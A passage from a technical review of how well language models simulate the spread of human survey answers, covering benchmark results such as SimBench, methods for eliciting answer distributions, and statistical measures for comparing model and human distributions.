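*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of human behaviour than opinion surveys do. It combines 20 datasets in which people from more than 130 countries answered surveys, chose between gambles, judged moral dilemmas, rated jokes and described their own personalities. One part has 7,167 questions about everyone in a dataset, and another has 6,343 about groups that share one characteristic, such as an age range. The researchers left out groups defined by combinations of characteristics because they would be too small to estimate reliably what share of people gave each answer.

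The score uses total variation distance: half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. SimBench compares the model with a uniform guess, which gives every option the same share:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people ÷ uniform guess's distance from people)

A perfect match scores 100, and a model that does as well as the uniform guess scores 0. The narrow model in the opening table is 0.6 from the human shares, while a uniform guess is 0.2 away, so this formula gives the model −200. In practice, the researchers divide by the uniform guess's average distance across the whole dataset, because a question on which people split evenly would otherwise require dividing by zero.

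Of the 45 models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, scored highest with 40.80, meaning it closed about 40% of the gap between a uniform guess and the human answers. GPT-4.1 scored 34.55, most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Models did best on ordinary survey questions and worse on choices such as gambles and moral dilemmas. Even the leading models often did worse than a uniform guess on conspiracy beliefs, manipulative personality traits and ratings of jokes.

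Larger models scored higher. Hu and colleagues describe the trend as log-linear, meaning that each doubling in size adds roughly the same number of points. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models scored −12.04 with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), 23.76 with 32 billion and 27.61 with 72 billion. The score rose about 10 points per doubling up to 32 billion but only about 3 after that, so the trend may flatten at larger sizes.

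Letting models reason for longer made almost no difference to their scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.80 to 39.46 with a reasoning budget of 4,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), and the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 27.77 at low effort to 28.99 at high effort. The researchers suspect that step-by-step reasoning makes answers too rational to match people who rely on quick judgements, but they did not test this explanation.

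Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with versions that had undergone instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. On questions where people largely agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. They measured disagreement with normalised entropy, which is 0 when everybody gives the same answer and 1 when all answers are equally common. The benefit of tuning shrank as entropy rose and disappeared at about 0.8. On the most divided questions, tuning made the models worse. The divided public in the opening table has an entropy of 0.93, so tuning would probably make a model worse at predicting its answers.

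A further analysis split the effect of tuning into a gain of 6.46 points, probably from following the instructions better, and a loss of 1.74 points from narrower answers. However, the researchers read the base models' distributions from their answer probabilities while asking the tuned models to write down percentages, so some of the difference may come from the method.

Models also did worse when they predicted a particular group's answers instead of the general population's. The average drop was 9.91 points for groups defined by how religious they were, but only 1.24 for groups defined by gender. The researchers chose questions on which groups differ most, so the drop on ordinary questions is probably smaller.

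Newer SimBench scores are hard to find. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026), which appeared in November, still cites 40.80 as the best result, although much stronger models have come out since. Other tests of recent models show mixed results. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 estimated results from the newest releases of opinion surveys. Their estimates had an average total variation distance of about 0.06 from the survey results, so changing roughly 6% of the answers would have made them match. A conventional statistical model using demographics was almost as close, at 0.068.

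The results were worse in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026), which simulated the participants in 15 social science experiments. Strong general ability evidently does not guarantee realistic spread, since three frontier models matched the human distributions less well than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much smaller open model. In one experiment, none of the three frontier models varied its answers within an experimental condition.

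### Where the fit is worst

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compares eight models with people in 66 countries and regions on 144 World Values Survey questions. Its score uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement along the answer scale needed to turn one distribution into the other. The score is 1 minus this distance divided by its largest possible value, so a perfect match scores 1.

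GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.86. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest for the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895), and lowest for Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). On a four-point question, the US score corresponds to moving each answer by 0.31 points on average, and the Egyptian score to 0.64 points.

A high score can still be unimpressive if a simple baseline scores higher. Liu and colleagues also measured how well the average of all countries' answers matched each country. For most countries, including Chile, this average matched better than DeepSeek-R1's answers did. However, the prompt in this test did not mention a country, so the model had not been asked to represent any particular one. When the researchers told GPT-5 to answer as somebody from China, its score for China rose from 0.835 to 0.895.

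Naming a country can also make a model overcorrect. About 31% of Russians told Pew that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, and 42% said it is acceptable. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model how a Russian would answer, it assigned 73.9% to "unacceptable" and 0.5% to "acceptable". The model moved away from its default answer, but it almost eliminated the answer Russians gave most often.

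Studies disagree on whether prompting a model in a population's language brings its answers closer to that population's. Durmus and colleagues translated questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish and found that the model's answers did not become most similar to those of people who speak these languages. Liu and colleagues found that using the questionnaire's own language improved the fit in over 82% of 240 comparisons. Their study tested newer models, used official translations of the survey questions and asked for percentages instead of reading answer probabilities. Any of these differences could explain the better result.

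Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 101 World Values Survey questions. Mentioning the country brought the models' answers closer to human answers on religiosity and gender roles, but questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult. The models gave one answer per question in each setting, so the test shows whether an answer moved towards a country's views, but not whether the model reproduced the spread of those views.

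Shankar and colleagues looked more closely at religion, comparing five families of models with Pew's surveys in 12 Asian countries and territories. The models represented opinion on broad social issues fairly well but consistently misrepresented religious views, especially those of minorities. Describing the respondent or using the local language helped only partly. This is compatible with Wedgwood and colleagues' finding, because answers can improve a lot and still be far from the human ones. An average over all questions can easily hide errors about religion, which is the subject of only 12 of the roughly 240 WVS questions in *ACE-Align* (2026).

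### When the reference itself is at fault

An old survey can make an out-of-date model look accurate. Saha and colleagues tested six models on 10,360 pairs of survey results, each pair covering the same question and country in different years. They first removed the quarter of questions on which each model did worst. In 80–87% of pairs where opinion had changed at least moderately, a model's predictions for both years were closer to the results from the same one of the two years. Stating the year improved 20–44% of predictions but made a similar share worse.

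When the prompt gave no year, the newest survey was the closest match in only 46–48% of cases. Liu and colleagues found that models matched recent opinion better than older opinion, but they compared only three waves. Both findings can be true, since the newest survey may be the closest match more often than any other survey, yet still in fewer than half of cases.

The problem is greater outside the West. Where opinion had changed strongly, the models predicted both years accurately in 35% of Western pairs from the WVS, but in an average of 16% in the Middle East and North Africa and in South and Southeast Asia. Where opinion was stable, accuracy was 71–73% in the West, the Middle East and North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa. New data will help only gradually, because the provisional WVS wave 8 files available in April 2026 covered just 24 countries and territories.

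An unrepresentative sample causes a different error. Only eight of SimBench's 20 datasets used representative sampling. Its prompts describe the people who took part, such as US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform, so the comparison is fair. But a good score doesn't show that a model can predict Americans in general. Pooling countries can also make a sample unrepresentative. The data in *ACE-Align* include 1,000 Chileans and 1,692 Indians, though India has roughly 70 times as many people. Giving every country equal weight, as *Conditional Values* does for some estimates, produces an average of the countries surveyed rather than of the world's population.

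Weighting does not always change the result much. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), adjusting groups to their population shares left the measured fit almost unchanged. Reporting results with and without weighting is an easy way to check whether it matters.

Translation can mean that the model and the respondents answered different questions. Pew interviewed people in Asia in local languages but published the questions only in English, so Shankar and colleagues hired translators to put them back into those languages. The translators largely agreed with one another, but their wording may still differ from what respondents heard. SimBench avoids this step by using English throughout, which keeps a model's language skills from affecting its score, but many of the people in its surveys answered in another language.

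Finally, the results may be in the model's training data. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think that asking for whole distributions largely reduces it. That defence is weak for opinion polls, because polling organisations publish the percentage of people who gave each answer, and GlobalOpinionQA is a public dataset. A model that has memorised these percentages can score well without being able to predict answers to a new question.

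Surveys released after a model's training are safer, but they often repeat old questions, so a model can still get much of the answer from earlier results. Evaluators can learn more from repeated questions where opinion has recently changed, like the one about army rule in Bangladesh, because an answer remembered from an earlier survey will be wrong.

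## Getting a distribution of answers out of a model

The same model can give evaluators several very different distributions for one survey question, depending on how they obtain its answers. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) asked GPT-4 to represent groups such as Democrats, women and the people of particular countries. When they used the probability it assigned to each answer, its distributions had an average total variation distance of 0.550 from the human distributions, worse than the 0.363 of a uniform guess. When they asked it to write down percentages instead, the distance was 0.229.

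There are five common methods:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | One question with lettered options | The probability that the reply starts with each letter |
| Repeated sampling | The same question, many times | A count of each answer |
| Free text | The question without its options, many times | Written answers to sort into categories |
| Personas | The question with many descriptions of people | One answer per persona, pooled |
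| Stated shares | One question and a named population | A percentage for each option |

Stated shares are a form of estimation, in which the model directly predicts what share of people give each answer. The other methods are forms of emulation, in which the model answers as one person and the evaluator builds the distribution from many answers or from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer.

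### Reading the first token

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the standard procedure. The evaluator writes out the question, lists the options as A, B, C and so on, and ends the prompt with "Answer:". The evaluator then takes the model's probability for each option letter as the next token and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. For example, if a model gives A a probability of 0.36, B 0.18 and C 0.06, the total is 0.6, so the rescaled shares are 60%, 30% and 10%.

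This takes only one run per question, but the discarded 0.4 can matter. Some of it may belong to "I", the start of "I can't share personal opinions", or to "Sure", after which the model could pick any option. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most likely first letter with the full written reply for six open models on 414 opinion questions. For the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the two disagreed in up to 66% of cases, partly because it refused to answer about half the questions. For the largest Llama 2 model, the mismatch fell to 13%.

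Newer evidence is more favourable. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found that first-token probabilities closely tracked repeated answers to World Values Survey questions with fixed options, though it doesn't extend this claim to open-ended text. We should expect close agreement if a model replies with only a letter, because sampling at a temperature of 1 then draws from exactly these probabilities. Evaluators can read some full replies to check whether the model does this before they rely on first-token probabilities.

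Labels and option order also distort the probabilities. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, and shuffled the options. With four options, an unbiased model would choose the one labelled A a quarter of the time on average, but all the models departed substantially from this. When the researchers averaged over the orders, the base models' answers were close to uniform, even on questions where nearly everybody in the census gave the same answer. Such a model will seem to best represent whichever group has the most evenly spread answers, regardless of what that group believes.

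An example meant to show the reply format can have a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues included an example ending in "Answer: C", C was the largest Llama 2 model's most likely first letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when they only told it to start with a letter.

Evaluators often correct for order effects by reversing the options in half of the prompts. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) did this after finding that a reversal moved a small model's average answers by about a fifth of the scale. This makes the average fairer, but it can create false spread. Suppose a model always picks the first option on a five-point scale. With half the prompts reversed, half its answers will be 1 and half will be 5, so the SD is 2 and the model seems to represent a completely polarised public. Reporting the spread separately for each order would expose the error.

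### Sampling the same question many times

Running the same prompt repeatedly and counting the answers captures whole replies, including refusals, but a post-trained model often gives the same answer every time. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It chose A in all 200 runs. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of runs, and when they told it not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52%.

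Raising the temperature won't spread out a model's answers enough if the model strongly favors one option. A model gives each token a raw score, and with two options, the odds of the higher-scoring one are e^(gap / temperature), where the gap is the difference between their scores. Jang and colleagues found gaps of more than 14 on some tasks. With a gap of 14, getting 70:30 odds requires a temperature of 14 / ln(0.7/0.3), or about 16.5, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. At 2, the model would still choose the higher-scoring option 99.9% of the time. No temperature can produce an exactly even split, because the higher-scoring option always stays slightly more likely.

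Asking for many answers in a single reply works better. Meister and colleagues had models write a sequence of 30 letters, each standing for one person's answer, so that a model could take its earlier letters into account. With this method, GPT-4's distance from the human shares was 0.278, about half the distance for first-token probabilities. Thirty answers is a small sample, so even draws from the true human distribution would miss it by 0.115 on average. The answers also depend on one another, so an evaluator cannot treat them as coming from 30 independent respondents.

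Sampling takes many runs when the list of options is long. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) required a distribution over about 300 airports that travellers might fly to. Asking the model for one airport per run would take thousands of runs to estimate the rare destinations. First-token probabilities don't help much either, because an airport code can take several tokens, and working through all the candidates would take 300 to 900 runs per distribution.

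### Sorting free text into categories

An evaluator can avoid the effects of option order and labels by leaving the options out. The model answers in its own words, and a person or another model assigns each answer to a survey category. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) did this with an interview format in *Emulate or Estimate?*. They gave a base model an interviewer's question, such as how the participant would describe the household's finances, followed by "PARTICIPANT:", and the model continued the text. To get a Democrat's answer, they added an earlier exchange in which the participant said, "I am a Democrat."

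Some answers fit no category. A judging model could categorize 79–87% of each base model's answers, and the researchers left out the rest. If undecided people tend to ramble, for instance, dropping unclear answers will make the population look more decided than it is. Post-trained models seem to give such answers less often. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), 1.3–3.9% of answers from three post-trained models matched no option or missed the point of the question, and letting the models reason first cut this to 0.3–2.2%.

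The judge makes mistakes too. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that their judge chose the same category as a human expert for 74% of 200 answers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.66 out of a maximum of 1. Such errors can add spread that wasn't in the answers. They may also remove spread, for example when the judge confuses "strongly agree" with "agree".

Training a judge for the task can make it much more accurate. Wang and colleagues used a model to match written replies to lettered options. Before training, the model was right 35% of the time with no examples and 72% with four. After training on about 1,000 labelled replies, it was right 99% of the time. Their task was easier than interpreting an interview, though, because the prompts that produced the replies had listed the options.

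### Running many personas

Most simulated surveys give the model a different persona for each answer and rely on the differences between personas to produce the spread. Jang and colleagues tested this on 100 OpinionQA questions with 100 personas described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. GPT-4o's pooled answers were a distance of 0.46 from the Pew results. The distance was similar, at 0.48, when they drew the personas from the people who had answered each question, so an unrepresentative set of personas did not cause the gap.

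Each persona's answers varied too little. The researchers ran 100 combinations of persona and question 50 times each, and in 57% of the combinations the model gave the same answer every time. If 60% of middle-aged Republican graduates support a policy but the persona always supports it, the simulation shows unanimous support.

Jang and colleagues then varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt, choosing a combination at random for each persona. The distance fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing only spaces, punctuation and the opening words reduced it much less. The gaps between Democratic and Republican personas also became more like the real ones, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68, so the extra variation was not all noise. But it still came directly from changes to the prompt, and nothing in the method ensures that a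 persona's answers vary as much as those of the people it describes.

### Asking for the shares

The evaluator can ask the model to state the shares directly by naming a population, giving the question and its options, and requesting a percentage for each option. This takes one request and no sampling. In Jang and colleagues' test, the distance between the stated shares and the Pew results was 0.22, less than half the distance for personas.

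Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared the same two approaches in more detail in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*. They took 84 policy questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans and divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race. For each of the 1,680 combinations of question and group, GPT-4o-mini either answered 20 times as a random member of the group or stated the whole group's distribution once.

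The stated distribution was closer to the human one, by Wasserstein distance, in 77% of combinations. The SD of the individual answers was 0.423 too low on average, largely because the model often gave the same answer all 20 times, while the SD of the stated distributions was only 0.042 too high.

The stated distributions were less accurate than the individual answers on some questions where nearly everyone in a group agreed, because the model spread its percentages too widely. On those questions, 20 identical answers were almost right. A statistical model given only the question, the group and the type of prompt explained about half of the variation in the stated distributions' accuracy on new questions, but similar models could not predict the accuracy of the individual answers at all. These results come from one small AI model, whose training data may include published results from the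 survey.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) made the broadest comparison, testing eight methods with ten open models on four political surveys from the US and Germany, for a total of 32 million simulated answers. Each persona described a real respondent. In the version with stated probabilities, the model assigned a probability to every option for each persona, and the researchers averaged these within groups such as women or people in their thirties.

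Stated probabilities fit the group distributions best overall. On three of the four surveys, they did better than making the model choose one listed option, and on the fourth they did slightly worse. On the 2017 German election survey, the distance from the group distributions was 0.331 when the model chose one option, 0.223 with stated probabilities, and 0.691 with first-token probabilities. These figures are for one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the reference case in the researchers' regression. Letting models reason first did not consistently help.

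The comparison favours stated probabilities in one respect, because the prompts for the single-answer methods asked for the "most probable" option. If 60% of similar people voted for one candidate, a model that followed this instruction perfectly would give that candidate 100% of the votes. The researchers were right to expect the instruction to help predict individual voters, but it makes the single-answer methods look worse at representing groups.

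Ahnert and colleagues also checked whether each respondent's answer stayed the same when the prompt showed the options as words or as letters, and in the original or reversed order. For the largest models, agreement was 0.27 for first-token probabilities, 0.60 for stated probabilities, 0.74 for a single listed option and 0.76 for free text, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Asking the model to state probabilities therefore reduces order effects but does not remove them.

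The shares a model states can still be far off. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) asked for the probability that a randomly drawn member of a named survey population would give each answer. Some probabilities were close to the human shares, but others missed by up to 23.5 percentage points.

The shares that models state also tend to be too even. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) reports average entropy on World Values Survey questions of 0.77 for people, 0.83–0.87 for three models' stated shares, and 0.17–0.51 for their first-token probabilities. This can produce odd rankings. When the prompt named no country, Mongolia was the second-closest match to one model's stated shares among 66 countries and regions, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly across the options.

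### Emulation and estimation compared

Grief-Albert and colleagues suspected that studies of simulated opinion disagree partly because they test different tasks on different kinds of model, so they gave both tasks to three pairs of open models, each a base model and its post-trained version. The questions were 59 four-option items on economic inequality from a 2019 Pew survey. The seven conditions were the general public, Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and upper-income people.

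For emulation, each model wrote 100 free-text answers to each question in each condition. The post-trained models ran at a temperature of 1.5 to encourage variety. For estimation, the models filled in a percentage for each option, and the researchers averaged several attempts from the base models. The table shows the average total variation distance from the human answers, so lower is better:

| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
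|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.142 |

A uniform guess scores 0.271. The base models were better emulators in every model pair and every condition, while post-training improved estimation in the two larger pairs. Despite the higher temperature, the post-trained models' written answers were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' answers were, measured by word pairs.

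The base models scored hardly better than the uniform guess, beating it in only 11 of 21 comparisons of model and condition. Six of those wins were for Democrats and very liberal people, whose answers were the least evenly spread, and none were for Republicans or very conservative people. Two other results count against the idea that the base models were answering almost at random. They beat the uniform guess in 20 of 21 comparisons on the Wasserstein distance, so their errors usually fell close to the right answer on the scale. They also reproduced much of the pattern of differences between groups.

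To measure that pattern, the researchers calculated the distance between each pair of groups, both among people and in the model. The two sets of distances correlated at 0.61–0.75 for the base models and 0.35–0.59 for the post-trained ones. The base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their human size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. *When Synthetic Users Fail* also found exaggerated group differences in post-trained Claude and Llama models, so this result is probably not limited to the three model pairs.

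It is less clear how far the advantage of base models extends. The survey covered one topic on which Americans divide by party, and the models were small by current standards. Developers don't release the base versions of their leading models, so outside researchers can't repeat the comparison on those models. The two kinds of model also received different prompts, an interview transcript for one and instructions for the other, which may explain some of the gap. For anyone who needs only the shares, asking the larger post-trained models for them was more accurate than collecting free-text answers from their base versions.

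### Knowing a distribution and producing it

Meister and colleagues first reported that a model can describe a distribution it fails to produce, which they called the knowledge-to-simulation gap. They measured the gap as the percentage increase in error when a model wrote out 30 answers instead of stating the share of each answer. It ranged from 9% for GPT-3.5 to 44% for Anthropic's Opus model. Some of the gap reflects the random error in a sample of 30, which doesn't affect stated shares.

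Jang and colleagues' artificial tasks are stronger evidence because the prompt gave the target distribution, so the model needed no knowledge of public opinion. GPT-4o's samples were 0.52 from the target on average, while its descriptions were 0.03 away. Six changes to the prompt, including feedback and step-by-step reasoning, reduced the sampling error to 0.43 at best. Giving the model an explicit procedure for drawing at random left the error at 0.48.

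*BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models state distributions more accurately than they sample them, while models trained on data about human behaviour tend to sample them more accurately. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second at sampling distributions and last at stating them. A ranking of models by one method can therefore be badly wrong for the other.

The two methods can differ in which answer they show as most common, as well as in how widely they spread the answers. Liu and colleagues asked three open models to represent particular countries and compared each model's most likely first token with the answer to which it assigned the largest percentage. The two differed on 37% of World Values Survey questions.

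A model that accurately states what share of people would give each answer can be used to estimate poll results. That accuracy doesn't show that its simulated respondents will disagree as people do, or that a chatbot's users will hear a range of views. To support either claim, evaluators need to sample the system with the prompts and settings it will run with. First-token probabilities can replace that sampling only if the replies consist of a single letter. For a product that writes free text, free-text replies are the better test, provided someone has checked the judge. A good match from personas supports a claim about the whole set of personas, but it doesn't show that each persona varies as much as the people it describes.

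Someone who needs individual answers can combine the approaches by asking the model for the shares and drawing from them with an ordinary random number generator, as Meister and colleagues suggest. *Sample What You Say* (2026) instead trains models to sample the distributions they state. Drawing separately for each question still ignores how answers to different questions are related. Suppose a model correctly states that 40% of people have credit-card debt and 30% have a car loan. The share with both could be anything from 0 to 30%, but independent draws will always put it at about 12%.

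## Measures that compare two distributions

The choice of measure for comparing human and model shares on a question can decide which model looks best. The table applies eight common measures to the divided public from the opening example, whose answers from 1 to 5 have shares of 0.30, 0.10, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.30. The narrow model has shares of 0, 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 and 0. The three-answer model has shares of 0.325, 0, 0.35, 0 and 0.325, so it never answers 2 or 4, which together make up a fifth of the public's answers. The uniform guess gives every answer a share of 0.20.

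| Measure | Perfect match | Narrow model | Three-answer model | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD ratio | 1 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0 | Infinite | Infinite | 0.15 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
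| Log loss | 2.17 | Infinite | Infinite | 2.32 |
| Brier score | 0.76 | 1.30 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

All the distributions have a mean of 3, so the differences come entirely from spread. The three-answer model has a perfect SD ratio but does no better than a uniform guess on total variation and Wasserstein distance.

In the formulas below, p is the share of people who give an answer, q is the model's share, and Σ means the sum over all answers. Logarithms are to base 2.

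### Measures of width

The SD ratio, the model's SD divided by the human SD, is the simplest measure of spread. It is below 1 if the model's distribution is too narrow and above 1 if it is too wide. It doesn't compare the averages, so it needs to be reported with a measure that does. *Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (2026), which tested simulated consumers on marketing studies, pairs it with Glass's Δ, the difference between the two means divided by the human SD.

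Averaging can hide errors in the SD ratio. If a model's ratio is 0.5 on half the questions and 1.5 on the rest, its average is 1, the same as if it matched the human spread on every question. Pooling data from different times can have a similar effect. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, the model's optimism scores had an SD of 16.2 across the whole dataset, close to the CFOs' 17.6, but the ratio within a single quarter averaged only 0.75. The model's average optimism varied more from quarter to quarter than the CFOs' did, which offset most of the effect of its smaller spread within each quarter.

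Unlike the SD, entropy works for options with no natural order, such as political parties:

entropy = −Σ q log q

Normalised entropy is entropy divided by the logarithm of the number of options. Evaluators have to compare the model's entropy with the human figure because a higher value is not always better. A uniform guess, for example, has higher entropy than the public's answers.

Entropy depends on the sizes of the shares but not on which answers they belong to. Suppose the public's shares were 0.10, 0.30, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10, so that most people held mild views. The entropy would still be 0.93, but the SD would be only 73% as large.

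### Comparing shares answer by answer

As a formula, the total variation distance is:

total variation distance = ½ Σ |p − q|

Total variation distance is the smallest fraction of the model's answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. For the narrow model, 60% would have to change, all of them from 3 to either 1 or 5. The measure's weakness on an ordered scale is that it ignores how far each answer moves. Moving 10% of the public from 1 to 2 produces a distance of 0.10, and so does moving them from 1 to 5.

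Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence uses the ratio of the shares:

KL divergence from people to model = Σ p log(p / q)

If people give an answer that has zero probability under the model, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. KL divergence is therefore a strict test for missing answers, but it doesn't measure how serious the loss is. The narrow model omits the answers of 60% of people and the three-answer model omits those of 20%, yet both have infinite divergence. Some evaluators replace each zero with a small number, but the result then depends heavily on the number they pick. For the narrow model, each tenfold reduction in that number adds about 2 to the divergence.

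Swapping people and model in the formula also changes the result. The divergence from model to people is 1.6 for the narrow model and 0.36 for the three-answer model. Both are finite because people give every answer that these models give. A published KL divergence is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator states its direction.

Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each distribution with m, the average of the two:

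JS divergence = ½ Σ p log(p / m) + ½ Σ q log(q / m), where m = (p + q) / 2

It runs from 0 to 1 and has the same value whichever distribution comes first. It is higher for the three-answer model (0.12) than for the uniform guess (0.04), because it penalises missing answers more than total variation distance does. Like total variation distance and KL divergence, it doesn't account for the order of the options.

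Published JS figures are easy to misread. Some researchers use natural logarithms, which lower the maximum from 1 to 0.69, and some report the JS distance, which is the square root of the divergence. These choices produce four conventions, so the narrow model's result could be reported as 0.30, 0.44, 0.55 or 0.66. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* uses three of the four in different tables. Wu and Bodhwani recommend stating the logarithm base and whether the figure is the divergence or the distance.

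Measures that ignore the order of answers can still disagree about which model is closest to people. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models' answers to a security survey with those of human experts. Agreement looked high by JS divergence, but a score based on chi-square distance gave consistently lower agreement and ranked the models markedly differently. In its usual form, chi-square distance divides each squared difference by the expected share, so an error on a rare answer counts more than an equal error on a common one.

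### Distance along a scale

Wasserstein distance takes account of how far apart the answers are. To calculate it for the narrow model, line up ten people and ten of the model's answers from lowest to highest:

| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Narrow model | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Gap | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

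The gaps add up to 12, so the average is 1.2. With shares instead of individual answers, the equivalent formula for a scale with steps of 1 is:

Wasserstein distance = Σ |P − Q|

Here P and Q are cumulative shares, the proportions of people and of model answers at or below each point. For the narrow model, they differ by 0.3 at each point from 1 to 4, and these differences again add up to 1.2.

The largest possible distance is the number of options minus 1, and dividing by it gives 0.30 for the narrow model. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) used this normalized distance with World Values Survey data in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*. Their worst result was 0.436, for the Chinese model Qwen3-4B simulating Chinese respondents. On average, its answers would have had to move 44% of the length of the scale to match the real respondents' answers.

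*Beyond Marginal Distributions* points out that total variation distance is a special case of Wasserstein distance in which every move between different answers counts as a distance of 1. Ordinary Wasserstein distance has the advantage that it counts small moves less than large ones. In the earlier example, moving 10% of the public from 1 to 2 gives a distance of 0.1, while moving them from 1 to 5 gives 0.4.

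This advantage depends on treating all steps on the scale as equal. The move from "neutral" to "agree" counts the same as the move from "agree" to "strongly agree", whether or not people see it that way. "Don't know" has no position on the scale, so evaluators have to leave it out or use another measure. And because small moves add little to the distance, a missing answer has little effect if the model gives a neighbouring one instead. After division by the length of the scale, the three-answer model's distance is only 0.05, which would be 0.95 on a similarity score where 1 is perfect.

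### Scoring each person's answer

Log loss and the Brier score compare the model's probabilities with individual answers, so they don't require a human distribution for each group. This is useful when the evaluator has only one respondent for each detailed persona.

log loss = average of −log(probability of the answer the person gave)

Brier score = average of Σ (q − o)², where o is 1 for the answer the person gave and 0 for the others

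Suppose a model gives the answers 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and a person answers 3. The log loss for this person is −log₂ 0.4, or 1.32. The Brier score is 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 0.46.

The true human shares get the best possible average score on both measures, but that score is above zero when people disagree, because no single set of probabilities can predict every answer. In the opening example, a perfect match has a log loss of 2.17 and a Brier score of 0.76. A model with a Brier score of 0.80 there is close to the best possible result, but it could look poor next to a model tested on a question where nearly everyone agrees.

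Subtracting the best possible score on each question makes questions easier to compare. This turns log loss into the KL divergence from people to model, so both are infinite for the same models. It turns the Brier score into Σ (p − q)². Squaring shrinks small differences, so the Brier score penalizes errors on rare answers only lightly. Neither score depends on the order of the options.

### Centre, width and shape

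A distance doesn't show what kind of mistake a model makes. It could have the wrong average, too little or too much spread, or the right amount of spread in the wrong places. The squared 2-Wasserstein distance separates these errors exactly. To calculate it, line up the answers as before, but square the gaps before averaging them. For the narrow model, the squares add up to 20, so the result is 2.0. It has three parts:

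squared distance = (difference in means)² + (difference in SDs)² + 2 × human SD × model SD × (1 − r)

The first part measures the error in the centre, the second the error in width and the third the error in shape. The correlation between the lined-up answers is r. According to *Multiple factor analysis of distributional data* (2018), r equals 1 only when the two distributions have the same shape, whatever their means and SDs.

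The average squared gap equals the square of the average gap plus the variance of the gaps. The average gap is the difference in means. The variance of the gaps is (human SD)² + (model SD)² − 2r × human SD × model SD, which rearranges into the width and shape parts. *Basic statistics for probabilistic symbolic variables* (2011) gives a full proof.

The next table shows the formula's results for five models. The "lopsided" model matches the public except that it moves 10% of the answers from 1 to 5.

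| Model | Centre | Width | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 1.36 | 0.64 | 2.00 |
| Three-answer | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Uniform guess | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Lopsided | 0.16 | Under 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Always answers 3 | 0 | 2.60 | 0 | 2.60 |

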